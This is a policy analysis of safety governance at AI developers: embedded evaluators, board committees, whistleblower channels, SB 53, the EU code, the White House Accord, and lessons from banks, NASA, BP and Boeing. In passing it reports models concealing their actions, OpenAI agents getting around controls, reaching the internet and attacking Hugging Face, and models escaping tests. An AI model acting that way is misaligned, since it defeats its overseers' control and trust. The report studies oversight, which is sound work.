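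METR's work on Anthropic's Risk Reports comes closer still to auditing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a draft of Anthropic's internal criticism, five passages missing from the public version, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR was reviewing a case that Anthropic had chosen to make, whereas an internal auditor with the board's support can choose what to examine, including subjects that management would prefer to avoid.

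### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer for a long period, with nearly the same access as employees. They can watch training as it happens, talk to the engineers, and find out whether an odd result was an isolated failure or part of a pattern.

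In a pilot in July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks, and the two found serious flaws in its monitoring. This suggests that inside access is worth having. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and kept their devices on the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed, so the public had to take a good deal on trust.

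Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture's evaluators may be honest, but a harsh report could lose their colleagues a valuable partner.

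Anthropic's agreement with METR looks stronger. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will get access similar to that of Anthropic's risk team, but not to user data, legal material or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can't forbid METR to publish its analysis and can only ask it to redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance. Punto Informatico also says that evaluators must be independent, for example by owning no shares in the developer and taking no funding from it. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic paying Accenture, unless the condition applies to only some of the three tiers into which Anthropic plans to divide its evaluators.

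OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, according to ITPro. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's.

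Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will examine whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. Apollo has also secured the right to publicly explain the limits OpenAI places on its work, which the summer's evaluators could not fully do.

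Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. OpenAI's own description supports his criticism. The company offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. An evaluator with this access can study the agreed question well, but may need permission to follow a strange result into another team's records.

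CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted in October that the pledges had left open whom the evaluators would report to. If the evaluators send their full reports only to the safety team, a safety team that has lost its independence can suppress them.

### What a board safety committee needs

Suppose a committee of directors receives the audit finding about nine days of unreviewed use and, in the same week, an evaluator's report that the same model sometimes hides what it has done. Either might seem manageable alone, but someone on the committee has to recognize that together they mean forty engineers worked for nine days with a model that may have concealed some of its actions.

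At least one director therefore needs enough technical knowledge to ask whether the evaluators tested the model hard enough, and the committee needs money to hire its own advisers. The reports should use the same terms and thresholds. Schuett warns that a board can suffer "assurance fatigue" when auditors, evaluators and compliance staff all report separately, and he recommends combining their reports where appropriate. The committee should still insist on seeing their disagreements, since a polished joint report could easily hide them. When an auditor and an evaluator draw opposite conclusions about a safeguard, their disagreement is some of the most useful information the directors receive.

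The committee's members also need to be independent of management. A director who works for the chief executive, or whose wealth depends on the next launch, has a reason to treat the nine days as a paperwork problem. The head of audit, the lead evaluator and the safety officer should all be able to meet the committee without the chief executive present. If the committee also appoints the head of audit and sets her pay, management will find it harder to influence her.

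In the 2023 survey, 30 of the 37 experts who answered the question wanted developers to have a permanent board committee on risk. Such a committee needs power over the chief executive, and OpenAI's history shows that a legal right to dismiss him may not be enough. In November 2023 the board fired Altman. Its members reportedly felt he had withheld important information and even lied to them. After protests from staff and the public, Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome, but directors with a documented finding could at least have explained their decision better.

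Dismissal is also too drastic for most problems. A committee would more often need to delay a release, order another audit, set a deadline for a repair or reduce the chief executive's bonus. If it can do none of these things, management can ignore its concerns.

### Reporting channels for staff

Sometimes an employee knows about a danger before any auditor or director does. Schuett imagines an engineer who sees early signs that a model is seeking power. The research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire her if she speaks up. If the safety officer always sides with the research lead, the engineer needs another way to reach the board.

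Schuett suggests that an employee with a safety concern take it to internal audit. The auditors don't report to the research lead, and because they work for the company, she can show them secret test results without disclosing them to outsiders. They could take the matter to the board and advise her on how to protect herself. Schuett admits that this isn't a typical job for auditors. It also gives management another reason to try to control them, so staff should be able to go directly to an independent director too. Anthropic already sends complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to at least one director.

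An anonymous reporting form offers limited protection when only four people have seen a test result, so protection against retaliation matters more. A company that requires the board's consent to dismiss its head of safety could also require one independent director's consent to dismiss any employee who has recently reported a safety problem.

Contact with outside evaluators raises similar difficulties. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. CNBC reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI does have secrets to protect, and developers worry that evaluators could carry them to rivals. But an engineer who has to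 guess which conversations could get her fired will probably say nothing. Staff need written rules on what they may tell an evaluator, and someone outside their own management to ask when the rules are unclear.

Internal auditors can test a reporting channel as they would any other control. They can check how long each of last year's reports took to reach a director, what the company did about it and whether the person who made it still works there. If a company of several thousand people had no reports, the auditors should ask staff whether they know the channel exists and would dare to use it.

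## What laws and public commitments require

California's SB 53 requires large developers to have a channel through which certain employees can anonymously tell the company if they believe in good faith that its work seriously endangers the public or breaks the Act. A legislature can require such a channel much more easily than it can ensure that whoever reads the complaints has the power to act on them. Most rules and pledges covering frontier developers concern documents, tests and deadlines, and leave the companies to decide who is responsible.

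The table covers the two main laws in force and two voluntary pledges from the autumn of 2026. New York, Illinois and Connecticut have also passed laws.

| Instrument | Who it covers | Start | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models; signing the code is voluntary | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
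| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 | California Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | Six companies that signed it | 29 September 2026 | None | None |
| Paris call | Ten companies and six governments that signed it | November 2026 | None announced | None announced |

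### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has the most detailed rules on who does what. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter promises to divide responsibility for "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The code describes four jobs, and a developer that fills all of them, as appropriate for its risks, is presumed to have kept this promise.

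A committee of directors or another independent body oversees the whole process. The executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks their work creates. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and is responsible for risk assessments. Someone such as a head of internal audit tells the directors whether the process is adequate. This structure is close to Schuett's three lines, with a board committee above them.

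The monitoring executive "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" that may produce the risk. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 was also its chief science officer, so he could not have filled the monitoring job. In a company organised like OpenAI, Mia Glaese could not fill it either, because she runs both research and safety. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, could do so if she counts as a member of top management. But the rule on separate duties would allow Jain to report to Glaese, even though Glaese is too close to research to do the job herself.

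The code also requires boards to oversee whether the people with these jobs have enough staff, money, information and computing power for the risks involved. An evaluator who can run only one-hour tests could cite this requirement when asking for more computing time. The code suggests that one sign of a healthy risk culture is staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns.

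A developer can avoid the separate executive in two ways. It can decline to sign the Code of Practice and show by other means that it complies with the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Or it can sign and argue that it has suitably divided responsibility differently, because filling the four jobs only creates a presumption that responsibility is suitably divided. Smaller companies have lighter duties. Still, the Commission can now request information, demand access to models and order recalls, so a company that chose its own arrangement should expect to defend it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the chapter may also shape what people expect of developers elsewhere.

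The code's reporting deadlines give a developer another reason to have a central compliance function. When a signatory's model causes a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send the authorities a first report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. If an engineer traces a breach to the model on Monday but the lawyers don't hear about it until Friday, the company may have used most of its five days before anyone who knows about the deadline can start on the report.

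### California's SB 53

When Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States (*California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). The law requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects, the ninth of which is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes" (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025).

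The framework provisions don't specify further who is responsible, so a developer doesn't have to have a safety team, a board committee, internal auditors or the accountable officer that Anthropic had proposed. A developer could probably satisfy the ninth item by writing that senior executives review each release, as long as they then do so.

The law requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. If a company chose to name a safety officer with a veto over releases in its framework, it would therefore be harder for the company to abolish the veto quietly. This gives companies a reason to leave the officer out of the framework.

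SB 53 also forbids a large developer from making materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. For example, a press officer might announce in good faith that all models went through the required review, when an internal auditor knows that forty engineers used one model for nine days before anyone reviewed it. A compliance function could prevent this by checking such statements with the people who hold the records. If nobody checks, the company may find it hard to argue that the statement was reasonable.

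SB 53 bars retaliation against certain employees who disclose a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over them or a colleague with authority to investigate. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. The law might therefore give little help to the two former employees who believe OpenAI dismissed them in October over communications with outside evaluators, even if they are right.

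California legislators had considered stronger measures. According to the law firm Steptoe, earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for certain AI systems. Newsom vetoed one predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, early drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General make rules about the law's key definitions, while the final version only has the state's Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

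### Verification in the law's first year

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected before SB 53 took effect that the law provided no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on news reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. ARI campaigns for stricter rules, but the law's text largely supports the objection. A developer has to describe how it uses outside assessors, but the framework duties don't require it to use any.

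A year later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how California should implement SB 53. The title describes the approach behind the law, in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, and expects public bodies to verify their claims.

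Ziosi and colleagues think the law is a critical first step, but their recommendations suggest that verification has hardly begun. They say California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Ten months after the law took effect, they still considered it an open question how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Since finishing their work on the study, one contributor has joined the California office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

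Some incidents may go unreported because of how the law defines a reportable incident. Three of its four categories require death or injury, or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage to property. Nobody has reported anything on that scale from the attack on Hugging Face. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI's agents got around its controls during a test, but the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception, and lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' conduct was deceptive.

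So a company could have the most widely discussed AI accident of the year and still have a respectable legal argument that it did not have to report it. Compliance staff who looked only at the legal definition of a reportable incident might decide against reporting, while safety staff would want the authorities to know anyway. The company needs someone who can settle that disagreement.

The public can't see the reports that AI developers file with California, because the state exempts them from its public records law. The exemption protects secrets that a thief or a rival could use, but it also prevents journalists and researchers from comparing what a company told the state with what it told its customers. That comparison depends on whether the state has enough skilled staff to make it.

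### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual independent compliance audits from 2028, as Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie explains. Connecticut has a narrower law that covers internal channels for reporting risks and whistleblower protections.

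The Illinois audits address part of ARI's objection, because someone outside the company will have to check compliance even when no journalist or whistleblower has raised an alarm. But auditors need definite commitments to check. Suppose one company's framework requires the head of safety to approve each model in writing before staff use it, while another's calls for review by "suitable senior staff" "where appropriate". An auditor could find a breach at the first company by comparing dates, but might find none at the second even if its reviews were worse. Companies could then benefit from writing vague frameworks, unless auditors also report on whether the framework is good enough.

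Developers may also train several generations of models before the first Illinois audit. Members of Congress from both parties have proposed federal audits, testing before release and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but Tam notes that none of these proposals has become law.

### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on a voluntary promise instead. Mascellino reports that Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The administration now calls AI in general "super intelligence".

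The first of its four layers is a set of controls on models during training and deployment. These controls should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems or reach them in unintended ways. The last item is a useful addition to the usual list of weapons risks, because several developers' models did this over the summer.

For the second layer, The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. The text doesn't specify whether the team could halt a training run over the objections of the head of research. Because the team would be responsible for both checking the controls and seeing that problems are fixed, it could also end up judging its own work.

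The third layer is "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the accord leaves out most of what would make this promise meaningful. According to an unsigned analysis in the National Law Review, the accord sets no qualifications for the auditor, no standard of independence, no testing method and no requirement to publish the results. Business Standard reports that the government will not appoint a common auditor.

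Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could honour the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is reviewing, or agree on a scope that leaves out the worst risks. Her argument is sound, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter qualifications.

The European code shows that independence can be defined briefly. An independent outsider must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. People could argue about whether an ordinary audit fee creates financial dependence. Accenture's independence from Anthropic would be harder to defend, because Accenture both evaluates Anthropic and runs a joint business group with it. The accord would not require Anthropic to argue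 that Accenture is independent.

The last layer is "an independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find. The board can therefore learn of problems without relying on the chief executive. But the accord doesn't specify what the directors should do if an auditor finds something serious the week before a launch. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also has no penalties, so a company that ignored the committee would risk only embarrassment.

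At a later meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the signatories agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how they plan to put the controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The White House's list of attendees has SpaceX in place of xAI.

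On this timetable, a company must hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls being audited. An auditor who arrives early might help to improve the standards, or might agree to too narrow a scope because there may be no standards yet to judge it by. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian newspaper article, reports that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and that they stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls. In doing so, they at least acknowledged the largest gap in the accord. The weaker wording about the board committee is more worrying, because the directors are the only people in the scheme with power over the chief executive.

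### The Paris call

OpenAI and Anthropic made further promises in November, when they joined the Paris call for AI safety and security with Mistral, Cohere and six other companies. Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain also signed. According to BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers, disclose their models' capabilities and limits, and shut systems down when things go wrong.

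A company can't reliably keep a promise to shut down a system unless someone inside the company can give the order and knows everywhere the system is running. In July, OpenAI thought it had shut down a whole family of models, but six days later it had to stop a version it had missed.

To keep the Paris promise, a company needs an up-to-date list of where its models are running and someone on duty who is authorized to switch them off. The commitments BetaKit describes don't specify who that person should be.

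### The FTC investigation and California's lawsuit

Authorities can also use older laws that were not written for AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the FTC will compel executives to testify and companies to produce documents. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of a new federal task force that is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

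Investigators with these powers could find out who saw a warning and who decided to carry on, which OpenAI's technical report on the July attack doesn't fully explain. The prospect of such an investigation may make executives more careful, but it may also make them write less down, or copy a lawyer into every discussion of a bad test result in the hope of keeping it privileged. That would be a loss, because a safety function needs frank written records to learn from its mistakes.

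California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than the company had made public. It also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety, stonewalling the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up. OpenAI told NPR that it had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to do so.

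The court has not yet tested these allegations. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the legal grounds are consumer protection and public nuisance, and neither TheWrap nor NPR mentions a claim under SB 53. If the suit makes no such claim, California's first big case against a frontier developer since its AI law took effect rests on older and broader law.

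The state wants court-ordered changes as well as money. A court could, for example, order OpenAI to name the person who must approve a restart after an escape. That duty would be more specific than anything in SB 53, but it would bind only OpenAI. A settlement could impose the same kind of duty, and rivals might copy its terms to avoid being sued.

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring agreement with California already requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), an article in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks that relays a POLITICO report. The binding agreement was in force when the agents attacked Hugging Face.

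### Whether a required function works

None of SB 53, the accord or the European code requires a developer to make one person answerable for safety as a whole. The code comes closest, with its separate monitoring executive, but it deliberately leaves the heads of research and product responsible for the risks they create. This choice is defensible because a single officer who carried all the blame would give everyone else a reason to relax. But it also means a company can comply without anyone having to explain why a particular model went ahead.

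A developer that wanted to do the minimum to comply could appoint a vice president for risk who runs no products and give her two assistants. Its framework could promise that "senior leaders" will review each release. It could hire an auditor to examine only the filters on its public chatbot, and its board committee could meet for an hour in January. The European Commission could object that two assistants are too few, since the code requires appropriate resources. California would have trouble finding a breach as long as the senior leaders held their review meetings, and there is no body to hear complaints under the accord.

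OpenAI's experience in July supports the same conclusion. The company had a published framework, a safety advisory group and a committee of directors, and SB 53 had been in force for six months, yet staff still advised against stopping a test in which agents had reached the internet. This is only one case, and nobody knows how the summer would have gone without those arrangements. But the failure lay in what people knew and what they were willing to stop, and a duty to set up a committee does little to change either.

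Legal duties help a safety officer more if she already wants to use them. If the chief executive refuses her request for computing time, she can ask the board to record why it thinks the resources are appropriate under the code. If he wants to drop her veto from the framework, she can remind him that California requires the company to publish a justification within 30 days. Both arguments are stronger when someone outside the company is likely to check, so the Illinois audits may matter more than another rule about which positions a company must fill.

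## Evidence from central safety functions in other industries

No AI developer has had a powerful central safety function for long enough to show whether one works. Organisations in other risky industries have, and some have been studied closely. Figures are available for dozens of banks over many years. NASA, BP and Boeing each reorganised their safety staff after fatal accidents, and investigators later examined how well the new arrangements worked.

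### Risk officers at American banks

In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) asked whether American banks with stronger risk functions fared better in the 2008 financial crisis. They studied 72 of the 100 largest bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78% of the banking system's assets.

Ellul and Yerramilli scored each bank every year from 1994 to 2009 on six measures. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether she is an executive officer, whether she is among the bank's five best-paid executives, and how her pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two concern the directors' risk committee: whether at least one independent member has a background in finance, and whether it meets more often than the average committee. They used a statistical method to combine the six into one index, so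 they didn't have to decide which mattered most.

The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, which averaged 4.7% across the sample. Banks whose index was one standard deviation higher before the crisis (roughly the gap between a middling bank and one in the top sixth) had 10.6% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans and higher profits. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the same difference in the index was associated with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. For an average bank, that would be a useful but modest reduction in the average loss on its worst days, from 4.7% to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

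Having a chief risk officer can't explain much of this. Only 40% of the banks had one in 1994, but all did by 2008, and many still performed badly. The banks differed in how much the officer and the directors' committee mattered. When Ellul and Yerramilli separated the two, the lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during the crisis seemed to come mainly from better oversight by directors, while higher profits were associated with a better-paid risk officer. Over the longer period, neither measure had a significant effect by itself when they compared each bank only with its own past.

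It is hard to tell whether strong risk functions make banks safer, because a cautious bank may take fewer risks and also pay its risk officer well, without the officer preventing anything. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this explanation in banks' behavior after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. The banks with the highest tail risk that year had weaker risk functions over the following decade and didn't strengthen them any more than other banks did, which suggests that the crisis didn't change their cultures.

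The result held when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with its own past, which removes the effect of a culture that never changes. But a bank that became more cautious might cut its risks and promote its risk officer in the same year. To address this, they predicted each bank's index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their functions between 1998 and 2000. Reforms at those banks might push a bank to copy them, but shouldn't otherwise affect its risks years later. The result held again, though banks of similar size often do similar business, so this test is less reliable than an experiment. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain the whole pattern, which seems about right.

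In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with strong risk functions held fewer risky mortgage securities and traded fewer derivatives. In the 2012 version, neither difference is statistically significant once they fully control for bank size.

### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked more directly at whom the risk officer reports to. They compared banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008, and their profits over those two years. Banks whose risk officer reported to the board did significantly better than the others, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse.

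This result comes from a small number of banks. The full sample has 372, but Aebi and colleagues had information on reporting lines for only 85. Seven of those had a risk officer who reported to the board and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so two or three unusual banks could have produced the result. Aebi and colleagues also acknowledge that they had no valid way to rule out that some other difference between the banks caused it.

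Their larger sample gave less encouraging results. Neither having a risk officer among the top executives nor a dedicated risk committee made a significant difference to share returns in the crisis. Banks with more finance professionals on their boards tended to do worse, although the effect was significant in only some of the tests. Ellul and Yerramilli count a finance background as a strength, at least for risk committee members, so the two studies disagree about what makes a risk function strong.

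The study is a weak reason for an AI developer to give its head of safety a direct line to the board. It doesn't show how an officer who reported to both the board and the chief executive would have performed.

The studies agree more on when a strong risk function helps. Aebi and colleagues point out that a powerful risk officer may reduce profits in a boom, which is hard to justify to shareholders whose other bank holdings are doing well. Ellul and Yerramilli found that a stronger function was associated with higher share returns only during the crisis. A chief executive looking at the share price in 2005 could therefore have concluded that the risk department wasn't worth its cost.

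Both studies also measure outcomes for the banks and their shareholders, not for the people who lost their homes or jobs. They are therefore evidence about functions that protect the company rather than the public.

### NASA before and after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and struck the wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

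After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission called for an independent office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA. NASA created a central safety office that July, but its head could only set policy and give advice, and did not control the safety staff at the space centres. Those staff still got most of their money from the programmes they were checking. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended central funding in 1990, but NASA had still not introduced it when the shuttle Columbia was lost.

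In practice, each programme decided how much safety work to "buy" from a space centre. The manager of the shuttle programme was responsible for its overall safety and had a safety staff of one. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and NASA headquarters on safety, so before each launch he had to independently assess his own work.

During Columbia's flight, engineers who knew about the foam strike asked for pictures of the wing, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have proved it. Safety staff attended the relevant meetings but were largely silent. NASA had told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but people's actual behavior differed greatly from this.

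The Board also found that NASA had become used to making exceptions. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of the 4,222 shuttle hazards in its most serious category, in which a component failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. More than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in the previous ten years.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would set the engineering standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Board member Stephen Turcotte, as reported by Warwick of FlightGlobal. Separately, the Board recommended giving the central safety office its own budget and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff.

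The Board took as its models organisations with better safety records. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme had run reactors for a combined 5,500 years without a reactor accident. Its engineers controlled the technical requirements, and its director served for at least eight years. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force, was free of schedule and cost pressures. The launches it verified failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. The rockets and customers also differed, so verification may not explain the whole gap, and investigators who pick successful organisations will miss any that had the same structure and failed.

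NASA followed much of this advice. According to btw.media, it created independent engineering capacity and changed how managers ran missions. An outside task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight. During that flight, in July 2005, the tank shed another large piece of foam, and NASA paused flights again to redesign it.

The new arrangements had a proper test in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against the next shuttle launch because of the remaining danger from foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their objections and decided to launch anyway. Both officials accepted his decision, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The shuttle returned safely. The two officials could only advise, not veto the launch, but this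 time their objections reached the person in charge, and it was clear that he had overruled them.

### BP and Boeing

BP set up its central safety function after the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people and causing a vast oil spill. That September the company announced a safety and operational risk division under Mark Bly, who reported directly to the chief executive. The division placed its specialists in BP's operating businesses, where they could audit the work and intervene in technical decisions. An AI developer could place its evaluators in much the same way.

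By BP's own count, its most serious leaks of hazardous material fell from 74 in 2011 to 20 in 2015. Some of the fall probably had other causes, since BP sold refineries and oilfields in those years and everyone in the company had just seen how serious an accident could be. The improvement also didn't reach every site. In September 2022, a fire at a refinery that BP ran near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, reported in 2024 that a flood of alarms had made the emergency harder to manage. It also criticised the refinery for failing to learn from earlier incidents, although ensuring that sites do so is one of the main purposes of a central function.

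Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In September 2019 Boeing responded by creating a central product safety organisation, whose head reported to both the chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board. The organisation would also investigate employees' complaints of undue pressure. On paper, this is a good design, because it has two reporting lines and lets worried staff bypass their managers.

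In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. No one died. Boeing's factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without four bolts, and nobody had made the required record of the removal. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2025 that Boeing had failed to give its workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. A central organisation can miss unrecorded work even if it studies every report it receives.

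An expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration had already been reviewing Boeing's safety culture, and it reported in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff, some of whom doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Some Boeing employees certify aircraft on the government's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect them from interference, and the panel thought this had helped, but managers could still punish them through their pay and layoff ranking.

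### Why some functions worked better

Funding is a recurring issue. NASA's safety staff had offices, titles and a headquarters of their own, but the shuttle programme paid for their work. An AI developer could repeat this mistake without noticing, for example by having each product team pay for its own evaluations.

Control over exceptions seems to matter nearly as much. In the Navy's submarine safety programme, a manager who wanted to relax a requirement needed approval from both the technical authority and the organisation that checked compliance. The shuttle programme could grant its own waivers, and they accumulated. In the earlier hospital example, whoever decides that 6 successful attacks in 20 don't count as "reliable" is in effect granting a waiver. If that person runs the product, the safety function doesn't control the exception.

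The central staff also need their own sources of information. Shuttle safety staff went into meetings where the other side nearly always had more information and better analysis. Boeing's experts depended on a record that the factory hadn't made. Specialists placed in the business, as at BP, can see more of what happens there.

More safety layers don't always help. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board warned that backup systems add complexity, which can cause new failures. It also found safety roles at NASA so tangled that no single office assessed the risks to the whole shuttle. This counts somewhat against Schuett's preference for two teams covering the same risk. Two teams can help if both actually do the work and one person combines their findings.

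This evidence does not show that a safety officer needs an absolute veto. The Navy's engineers had something close to one, while NASA's officials in 2006 did not. Ellul and Yerramilli used a risk officer's pay as a sign of her power, but pay is weak evidence of whether she could stop a trade. The case for stop authority at an AI developer has to rest mostly on the reasoning about who bears the harm.

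### How far the comparison holds for an AI developer

Banks, airlines and oil companies have sometimes measured the wrong thing, even though they have a fairly clear idea of what failure looks like. Before an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, managers had been reassured by low rates of personal injury, which mostly reflect accidents such as slips and falls and reveal very little about the risk of an explosion. An AI developer that measures safety by how often its chatbot refuses harmful requests could make the same mistake, because that figure might improve every month while its models got better at escaping from tests.

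AI products also change much faster. The shuttle had flown for 22 years when Columbia was lost, so engineers could compare each foam strike with earlier ones, even if they drew the wrong conclusion. OpenAI had another version of Astra nearly ready for customers within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra. Engineers may have moved to a different model by the time a safety function understands how the previous one fails. Rules about who can approve an exception should stay useful for longer than test results, which is one reason to adopt older industries' governance before their measurement methods.

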